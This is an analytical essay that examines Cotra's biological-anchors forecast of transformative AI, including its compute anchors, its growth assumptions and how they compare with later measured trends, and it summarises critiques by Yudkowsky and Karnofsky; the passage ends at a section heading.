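People need frequent feedback to improve their error bars. Hammitt and Shlyakhter's standard example is weather forecasters, who are well calibrated because they forecast many similar events and quickly learn what happened. Physicists measured the lifetime of the neutron repeatedly over decades. Their errors shrank, but so did their stated uncertainties, and Shlyakhter found that the ratio of error to stated uncertainty did not improve.

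A second estimate is a useful check only if it doesn't depend on the doubtful factor in the first. For the Shuttle, the failure record of solid rockets was a useful check because it required no guesses about individual parts, and its thousandfold disagreement with the managers' number was reason enough to distrust that number. Repeated measurements of the speed of light were a weaker check in the years when the recommended value was wrong, because later teams probably shared methods or expectations with earlier ones.

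Estimates of a known AI system's training compute meet most of the conditions, and an outsider can sometimes compare them with the developer's own figure. Forecasts of next year's largest training run lack a settled formula for how much developers will spend, but they can be checked within about a year.

A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is less accurate, because its formula is disputed and nobody has measured the compute requirement. The usual alternative is to extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete. This avoids estimating the compute requirement, but the forecaster still has to guess how long a task must be to count as transformative.

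Energy projections may therefore be a better guide than physics to the error bars on such a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the compute requirement a 95% interval of 2 OOM either way. If that interval is as overconfident as the energy projections were, it should be about 8 OOM either way. At the illustrative growth rate of 1.2 OOM a year, the uncertainty in the date then rises from less than two years either way to almost seven, and to more if growth slows.

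## How was the biological-anchors forecast built?

Cotra's 2020 report defines the compute requirement as the amount needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew this amount to within ten orders of magnitude, so she took six guesses from biology, assigned each a probability, and combined them into one distribution. She then projected a single path for the compute that money could buy and calculated the probability that it would meet the requirement by each year.

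Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* says that Cotra's draft report is over 200 pages long with appendices and that probably few people have read all of it. That may be why summaries disagree. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, for example, counts five anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, whereas Cotra used six and put it at 10⁴¹.

### The brain's computation per second

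Cotra's starting number came from Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* in 2020. Carlsmith's most direct method is itself a Fermi estimate. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

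Cotra took 10¹⁵ as the central value for the brain. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because she expected 2020 network designs to be less efficient than the brain.

Earlier forecasters had also compared computers with brains. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ calculations per second and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2020, and predicted human-level AI by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with a mean date of 2028. Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware dates are for machines that could run a brain-sized program, whereas Cotra estimated the far larger amount of computation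 needed to train one.

### Three anchors based on neural networks

Cotra put most weight on the idea that developers would train a roughly brain-sized neural network in much the way they already trained smaller ones. The training compute is then a product:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, meaning the amount of experience a person gets through in one second. Its central value is 10¹⁶ FLOP.
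- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Its central value is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.
- K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. In a worked example, Cotra used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.
- H is the effective horizon length, the stretch of subjective time that one training example has to cover before anyone can tell whether the model did well.

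Cotra estimated P from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model would need to do this 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which she simplified by dividing F by about 30. An error in F therefore affects the training requirement twice. If the true F is ten times higher, P is too, and the requirement rises by 1.8 OOM (1 from F and 0.8 from P).

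Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that answers customer service calls gets feedback within minutes. But Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as quickly as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years. The horizon could be shorter because human trainers can reward promising early steps, and long chains of reasoning can be built from short ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

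Cotra split the range into three bands of 3 OOM each, and treated every power of ten within a band as equally likely. The short band runs from one second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium band runs on to 12 days, with a median of about 9 hours, and the long one to 32 years, with a median of about a year. (The report prints 8.8 hours as the bottom of the long band, but only 12 days fits its stated width and median.)

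With the central values, the long-horizon anchor works out as follows:

1. Raising 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters to the power 0.8 gives 3.8 × 10¹¹. Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples, about two per parameter.
2. Each example lasts one subjective year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, and each second costs 10¹⁶ FLOP. One example therefore costs 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. The product is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra's simulated distribution has a median of about 10³⁸.

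The same calculation matches the reported medians less closely for the shorter horizons. It gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP for the medium horizon, compared with a reported median of 3 × 10³⁴, and 2 × 10³² for the short one, compared with 10³¹. Cotra assigned distributions to K and α, so the medians don't have to equal the product of central values. But the reported medians rise by about 3.5 OOM from one band to the next, while the horizon rises by only 3. The 20-fold discrepancy for the short horizon corresponds to three or four years at the growth rates she assumed.

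She also used the formula to explain why no AI system in 2020 could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. A model with a tenth of a mouse's computing power and a one-hour horizon would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million. The formula is therefore consistent with what developers had achieved, but this only weakly supports it because the explanation came after the fact.

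### Anchors from a lifetime, a genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. A rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then multiplied by 1,000, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Her reasons were that AI systems need far more experience than people do (GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text), that human-made objects tend to cost 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and that babies are born with some useful knowledge. This gave a median of 10²⁷ FLOP, with a long tail above it.

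For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the neural-network formula but replaced the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10⁸. She set the horizon at one to 32 years, because evolution got its feedback one generation at a time. The median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, but thought the figure might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training would need long horizons.

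For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons appeared by the computation all animals perform per second. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed the typical ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm that performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ were alive at once. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second and 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Today's human population performs nearly as much per second as the nematodes, but humans add little to the total because there were few of them for most of history.

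Cotra thought developers could probably improve on natural selection, which is wasteful, but she kept the centre of the distribution at 10⁴¹. She called this "an easy fudge" to make up for computation she had left out, such as the activity of DNA in very simple animals. She did skew the distribution towards lower values.

Before combining the anchors, Cotra set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced it by smaller and smaller amounts from there up to 10²⁷. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, which raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP, and the short-horizon anchor lost about 10%.

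### The weights

| Anchor | Central calculation | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s × 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Formula with H = 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Formula with P = 7.5 × 10⁸, H = 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula with H = 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Formula with H = 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
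| Evolution | 10¹⁶ s × 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | No estimate | Above evolution | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement, asking how likely it was that a given amount of compute, or less, would be enough. She put the probability at 90% for evolution's amount, partly because AlphaStar had used less computation than evolution performed in a second, yet could do far more than the first animals with neurons. She put it at 80% for the long-horizon amount, although she could see how someone might defend a figure closer to a third. The three anchors that required the least compute received a combined weight of 35%, and the medium-horizon anchor received the largest single weight.

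Each anchor's estimate is a product of several factors, so errors in those factors multiply. The anchors are alternative answers to the same question, so Cotra combined them in a weighted mixture rather than multiplying them. This works like picking one anchor at random, with probability equal to its weight, and then drawing a compute requirement from that anchor's distribution.

### Why the middle barely moves

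The resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, yet its median is hard to shift. The anchors below the medium horizon hold 35% of the weight, and the long horizon, evolution and "none of these" together hold another 35%. The median therefore has to fall near the medium-horizon anchor, and how far away the other anchors are does not affect it. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

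To test how stable the median is, we can model each anchor as lognormal with a spread of 3 OOM and keep Cotra's medians and weights. The mixture's median is then about 10³⁵ FLOP, and its 25th and 75th percentiles are about 7 OOM apart.

| Change to the inputs | Rise in the mixture's median |
|---|---|
| Evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ instead of 10⁴¹ | 0.03 OOM |
| 10 points of weight moved from the short to the long horizon | 1 OOM |
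| Medium-horizon anchor 100 times higher | 1 OOM |
| Brain's computation ten times higher | 1.7 OOM |

The often-mocked evolution anchor could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 without visibly changing the forecast. An error in the estimate of the brain's computation matters far more. Overestimating it by a factor of ten raises the neural-network anchors by 1.8 orders of magnitude and the others by about 1, and Carlsmith's range is wide enough for the estimate to be off by several factors of ten.

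The stability shows that the median doesn't depend on the extreme anchors. It isn't evidence that the median is right, because the median would be just as stable if all six anchors were 5 orders of magnitude too high. The symmetry also comes from the weights, and putting 60% on the short horizon would give an equally stable median near 10³².

According to the forum post *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman's main objection in an April 2020 review concerned this ecumenical approach. The discussion there describes another way to combine two normal distributions for the same quantity, averaging their means and giving the more precise one more weight. For estimates of 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, each with a spread of 3 OOM, averaging gives 10³⁴·⁵ with a spread of 2.1 OOM, while an equal mixture has the same centre and a spread of 4.6 OOM. Averaging suits independent measurements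 of one quantity, but Cotra's anchors are competing accounts of what training requires and share a brain estimate, so the wider spread is better here.

### What a developer could afford

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on the growth of compute supply. Each supply-side input is a single value.

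Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she estimated how much companies would pay for a whole project and what share would go to the final training run, which implied that spending would double every two years (0.15 OOM a year). Spending would level off at 1% of the largest national economy, and then grow with that economy at 3% a year.

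For hardware, Cotra started at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years (0.12 OOM a year) until a dollar bought 10²⁴ FLOP. Recent progress had been slower than the long-run trend, but she didn't want to extrapolate a short slow period over many decades. Hadshar notes that Cotra considered the hardware numbers her least robust, especially after 2040.

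Algorithmic progress lowers the amount of compute required. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition by OpenAI researchers. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the compute needed to train a network to the level of AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI because, she argued, researchers could optimise directly for a narrow image test but not for a system that nobody had built. She therefore chose a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. That rate of progress proved far too slow. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she said there was "massive room for judgment" in that adjustment and that she had spent less time on this factor than on any other.

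She also limited how far each requirement could fall. The next table includes a simplified calculation of the year a developer could afford each anchor's median requirement. It uses only central values, counts algorithmic progress from 2025, and takes the US economy as $21 trillion in 2020.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Limit on the fall | Median affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 2029 |
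| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOM | 2037 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOM | 2044 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOM | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOM | 2063 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOM | 2078 |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 OOM apart in compute, and the forecast dates them 49 years apart. Effective compute grows by 0.36 to 0.42 OOM a year early on, then by 0.28 OOM a year or less once spending reaches its ceiling around 2042. This slowdown is why the anchors that need the most compute are dated so much later.

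The limits on algorithmic progress matter as much as the rates. If the medium-horizon requirement halved every 16 months, as in the image-recognition study, it would reach its limit of 3 orders of magnitude in 2038, and the forecast date would be less than a year earlier. Without the limit, the date would be about 2041.

### The distribution of dates

Cotra's model gives an 8% chance that a developer could afford the necessary compute by 2030, about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI lists the model's median as 2052, with the 10% point in 2031 and the 90% point after 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050. The probability never gets close to 100% because the model gives some weight to compute requirements that remain unaffordable. Cotra also assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more compute than evolution used.

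The median year is later than the 2044 the medium-horizon anchor alone gives. This is partly because the forecast puts 10% on "none of these" with no matching weight at the low-compute end, which raises the mixture's median. With the illustrative median of 10³⁵ FLOP, the simplified calculation gives 2048.

The parts of the forecast treat uncertainty very differently.

| Part of the forecast | How Cotra combined it | Uncertainty included |
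|---|---|---|
| Requirement under one anchor | Product of factors | Distributions for most factors |
| Requirement across anchors | Weighted mixture | Six distributions, with fixed weights |
| Affordable compute | Spending × FLOP per dollar | None, a single path |
| Algorithmic progress | Divides the requirement | None, one rate and one limit per anchor |

All the spread in the dates therefore comes from the requirement. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency.

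Cotra dealt with this by publishing a conservative and an aggressive version alongside her best guess. The forum post *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares them:

| Chance of transformative AI by | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The conservative version has a median of 2090. The versions are separate scenarios, and the best-guess distribution doesn't include the chance that one of the others is right.

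Hadshar reports a test of how much the single values matter. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with strong track records in such contests) predicted hardware prices, spending on the largest training run, and algorithmic efficiency. When the researchers put the median predictions into Cotra's model and left her compute requirements unchanged, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The largest part of the shift came from spending, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years.

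## How did the factors in that forecast compare with what happened?

Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, but recent measurements imply a factor of about 15. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, so it depends on the same growth inputs until that feedback starts. The table gives each input as a yearly multiple.

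| Factor | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson, early years | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | Close to 1 | 1.5 |
| Length of training runs | Part of spending | No separate factor | 1.4, part of spending |
| Training compute | 1.9 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.3 | About 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 | 2.5 | About 15 |

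The measured figures for spending, hardware and training compute are Epoch AI's November 2026 trends. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times for growth in training compute. The hardware trend starts only in 2023. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The figure of 3 for algorithms is much less certain than the others.

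This comparison scores the inputs, not the arrival date, which nobody can score yet.

### Two scores that don't match

In a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares an expected growth rate of 3.6 times a year with an observed rate of 10.7. He drew on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, where the corresponding figures are 2.5 and about 12.

The two observed totals differ only in training compute. Both include a factor of 3 for algorithms, but Alexander's has compute growing by a factor of 3.6 a year and Crox's by a factor of about 4. The 3.6 figure matches the product of Epoch AI's trends for chip speed, number of chips and training time. That product is too low because some records are missing.

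The expected figures are harder to reconcile. Crox's 2.5 follows from Davidson's settings, in which the world economy grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips rises 19%, and the share of those chips used for the largest run rises 55%. Together these give growth of 1.9 times a year, and software adds about 30%, which brings the total to 2.5. Cotra's long-run rates give nearly the same total. Neither gives Alexander's 3.6. He may have repeated that number by mistake, since it is also the measured growth of physical compute in the same post, or he may have used the faster spending growth that Cotra expected before 2025.

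The discrepancy matters more for the expected growth rate than for the observed one. Closing a compute gap of 12 OOM would take 30 years at 2.5 times a year and 22 years at 3.6 times. Using an observed rate of 12 times a year instead of 10.7 shortens the wait by only about half a year.

### Compute was on target until 2025

Astral Codex Ten judges both forecasters to have been close on spending and hardware prices. This seems to contradict the table, but Cotra's rates there apply only from 2025. For 2025, she assumed a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching that from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 required compute to grow by a factor of 4.2 a year. The largest known run, Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

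Part of that match came from two errors that offset each other. In 2022, Hadshar reports, Cotra raised her 2025 estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, and lowered the odds of a $1 billion run by 2025. She gave three reasons for the higher hardware figure:

- Nvidia's A100 chip was 2 to 3 times as powerful as the V100 she had used as a reference.
- Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the rental prices she had used.
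- Developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed, not a third.

Multiplied together, these corrections come to a factor of between 6 and 13.5. The last one fits Epoch AI's finding that utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year in a small sample of 22 models.

Cotra's rates after 2025 look too low so far. She forecast that growth in spending on the largest run would slow to a factor of 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't measure spending on any single run. Grok 4 remained the largest known run in 2026, which could mean that growth in the size of individual runs has begun to slow, or only that developers publish less about them.

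The forecast's rates were also meant to hold for decades, and no developer can multiply its spending by 3.5 every year for long. At that pace, a developer that spent $1 billion in 2025 would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the US economy around 2030, rather than in 2042 as she forecast.

### One image study set the pace for algorithms

Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress came mainly from Hernandez and Brown (2020), an OpenAI image-recognition study that covered only six networks from 2012 to 2019. The study's 16-month halving time is equivalent to a gain of 1.7 times a year.

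She had little other evidence. The study also cited software for solving planning problems, whose running time halved every 13 months over 21 years. According to a summary a colleague gave her, a 2013 survey of six fields implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, which lowered the rate of improvement to between 1.2 and 1.4 times a year. She thought it would be hard to optimise for a system that nobody had built, and that a transformative model might need separate advances in areas such as vision, language and motor control.

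If the true rate was 3 times a year, this adjustment accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the miss in orders of magnitude. The rest was already in the image study's estimate. Davidson's setting was also lower than the trend he described. An earlier Astral Codex Ten review quotes him as writing that algorithmic efficiency was "already doubling roughly once per year".

### Why later measurements disagree

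Later estimates are mostly higher than Cotra's, but they vary enormously.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet on images, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times |
| Changes in network design, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2 times |
| Epoch AI's historical estimate from December 2022 | 2.5 times |
| GPT-3 compared with a 2025 OpenAI model on one test | 2 to 5 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues' 2025 estimate | 3.5 times (95% interval 1.9 to 37) |
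| All of training, including the final stages | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| Matching a level that an earlier model reached | About 60 times |

The 10-times figure is Anson Ho's personal best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Including error bars, published estimates for the main phase of training range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Developers often keep training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful, so some trend lines are based on a handful of models.

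The statistical models used to fill these gaps also rest on doubtful assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made its growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year, up to nine times too high. A ninefold correction would reduce growth of 3 times a year to about 1.1 times, lower than Cotra assumed. Ho still thinks several times a year is likely, because different methods and individual comparisons support this.

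The task matters because some improvements help only in large training runs. Ho describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To reach the same performance, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, so the last five orders of magnitude are extrapolated.

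Measuring progress against a target as easy as AlexNet's performance would miss most of such a gain. Researchers had also found many of the easy savings on that task already. Astral Codex Ten reports that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

If algorithmic gains do grow with scale, compute and algorithms aren't independent factors, and a slowdown in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. In the experiment, most of the gain came from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Five smaller changes together gave a gain of less than 1.5 times, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

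Better data may explain much of the rest. Developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps explain the highest figure in the table, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A forecast of transformative AI depends on reaching a level of ability first, which is harder than matching a level that someone has already reached.

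Other gains are missing from most estimates. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes much of the recent speed-up to the compute that models use while answering, which Cotra's model didn't track.

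Forecasts today are still very uncertain. If compute grows fivefold a year, Ho's 80% interval for algorithms gives total growth of 1.0 to 2.4 OOM a year.

### The errors all pointed the same way

Cotra's yearly growth rates after 2025 are too low by a factor of about 2.5 for spending, 1.1 for hardware and 2.1 to 2.5 for algorithms, so their product is too low by a factor of about 6. If the measured rates continued, her forecast of effective compute would fall behind by about three quarters of an OOM every year.

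Three independent errors would all be in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this could be chance, but a shared cause, the investment boom, is more likely.

The direction of the errors was not obvious in advance. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that her hardware forecast was too fast, and gave an 80% chance that its milestones were too optimistic. One reader replied that AI-specific chips could beat the general trend for a few years, and so far they have. The superforecasters whose inputs Hadshar reports were even more cautious about hardware, expecting the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. They expected faster progress on algorithms than Cotra did, with a halving time of 1.6 years, but their question covered only image recognition. Together, their three rates give growth of about 2 times a year, which is further from the measured growth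 than Cotra's forecast.

### Hobbhahn's warning about single values

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post that released the report, Cotra warned that many parameters "aren't pinned down well". But the model used a single value for each growth rate, so its distribution of dates did not reflect uncertainty about those rates.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn called the model overconfident for this reason and wanted it to treat hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency as distributions that change over time. A reader of the comment on Cotra's draft noted that more uncertainty about growth would make both very early and very late dates more likely.

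Hobbhahn was right about the flaw, but a modest distribution would not have fixed it. Suppose Cotra had given her fastest growth rate, 0.42 OOM a year, a lognormal 90% interval reaching a factor of 2 either way. The interval would have run from 0.21 to 0.84, and the distribution would have given less than a 1% chance of growth reaching the measured rate of about 1.2 OOM a year. To include that rate, the interval would have had to extend a factor of about 2.8 either way.

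His own corrections were mixed. He assumed algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year, faster than Cotra did but about half the measured rate, and he expected hardware to improve more slowly than she did. He also lowered the computing power a transformative model would need and reduced the weight on the genome and evolution anchors. His median date moved to 2036. By December 2023 he had concluded that his hardware correction was probably wrong and that even his most aggressive version, with a median of 2032, was too slow. His own median was then 2030 or earlier.

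### What measured growth does to the dates

Astral Codex Ten claims that correcting only the algorithmic progress estimate would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current forecasts. Whether this is true depends on her limit on how far algorithms could reduce each requirement. The next table reuses the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, which has a limit of 3 OOM.

| Growth rates used from 2025 | With Cotra's limit | Without a limit |
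|---|---|---|
| Cotra's spending and hardware, algorithms at 3 times a year | 2044 | 2036 |
| All three at measured rates | 2038 | 2033 |

With Cotra's original rates and limit, the date is also 2044. Faster algorithmic progress barely changes the date if the limit stays in place, because algorithms reach the limit sooner. The limit now looks doubtful. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, they have already gained almost 3 OOM, more than the 2 OOM that Cotra allowed for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. But those gains are on tasks that models can already do, and may not carry over fully to a transformative system.

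Davidson's model gives a date for full automation of the economy. Crox changed two things in it, first separately and then together.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The growth rates alone brought the date forward by five or six years, and the lower requirement alone by about eight. Together they brought it forward by about eleven years, less than the sum, because each order of magnitude takes less time when growth is faster. Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios, dated 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone bring the model's date forward only to late 2034.

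Crox based the lower requirement on his estimate that AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from automating 1% of tasks to 100% takes about 6 OOM more compute, so full automation would need roughly 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and acknowledged that the figure was hard to support with evidence. About half of the shift from 2040 to 2030 therefore rests on measured growth, and the rest on a new guess about how much compute full automation needs.

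## Was the forecast's structure wrong, or only its inputs?

Critics have argued since 2021 that Cotra's forecast suffers from model error because her formula leaves things out and starts from an irrelevant number. If they are right, correcting her growth rates would not fix the forecast.

### Yudkowsky's case against brain-based estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superhuman AI since the 1990s, made the best-known case that the structure was wrong. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec in 1988 and with Open Philanthropy in 2020. He says that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but the second is hard to measure and they know almost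 nothing about the third. He thinks they can't predict the date without knowing all three.

Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2008, two years earlier than he had forecast, but human-level AI did not follow. His forecast had looked robust because even two tenfold errors in the same direction would have moved the date by only about seven years. But it had no term for the computation needed to train a brain-sized program, or for the knowledge needed to design one.

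Yudkowsky also denies that the amount of computation the brain uses constrains how much an artificial method needs. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, so it can do some tasks with far less computation. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would use that figure to estimate the power consumption of the first human-level AI. He thinks combining several such estimates doesn't help: "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you".

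Cotra's model represented better algorithms as a steady fall in the compute needed for one procedure. Yudkowsky expected researchers to switch to a different procedure that used computing power differently. His proposed test was whether a network built without the Transformer, which dates from 2017, could match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 with only about twice the compute, as it should if the compute requirement halves every two to three years.

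Later experiments support him on this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that the older LSTM design needed about 77 times as much compute as a Transformer at the scale of 2017's training runs, and 352 times as much at the scale of 2023's. GPT-2's scale falls between the two, so the smooth trend understated the effect of that single change by about 2 OOM. But the change can still be written as a multiplier, so it doesn't make the whole calculation irrelevant.

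### A bound instead of a date

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with much of the criticism of Cotra's model. He says it is built as if developers will create transformative AI by brute-force training on long tasks, which they almost certainly won't, and as if compute were the only major obstacle. He contrasts it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra's model leaves out factors that are easy to identify and almost certain to matter.

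He still thinks it can rule out some views. By 2060, according to the model, developers could afford almost any training run that anyone has proposed as necessary, and they would have had 40 years to solve other problems. The table shows his probabilities and the range he would find reasonable from someone else.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
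| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra's report made a similar argument. By the time developers can afford one particular route to transformative AI, somebody may well have taken that route or a cheaper one, so her dates are a soft upper bound. She expected the model to overstate the chances of transformative AI in the first few years, when data and testing would hold developers back, and to understate them by the 2070s, when researchers would probably have found another route. On balance, she treated the result as a rough central estimate.

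This is the weakest step in the defence. An argument that AI should arrive by the time a known method becomes affordable supports a minimum probability for late dates, but not a maximum probability for early ones. Karnofsky's ceiling of 50% for 2036 came from a separate judgement that too many uncertain things would have to go right. Current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, which makes that ceiling look more doubtful than his minimum for 2060.

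The dialogue's Open Philanthropy character raises the same objection, that an uninformative estimate can't also be predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that this has some merit and separates his two claims. He thinks the method provides very little information about dates, and he himself expects AI to come sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he offered few numbers, apart from a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030. He was probably right about the direction of Cotra's error, but his forecast contains little else that can be scored.

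A soft upper bound also requires the known method to work at all. Yudkowsky doubted this, and guessed that scaling up the GPT design would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3. So far his guess looks wrong. The largest known training run used more than 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the progress at the frontier to compute. In its data, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements added a factor of 7.5. The analysis covers only models without special reasoning training. No developer has reported training a network with close to the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters that Cotra assumed, so nobody has tested the method at that scale.

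One of his examples of a possible new method was mixture-of-experts, which splits a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input. He didn't expect it to succeed, but developers have since adopted it widely. Even so, Gundlach and colleagues put its gain at about a factor of 2, which fits easily into Cotra's term for algorithmic progress.

### A complicated model with few moving parts

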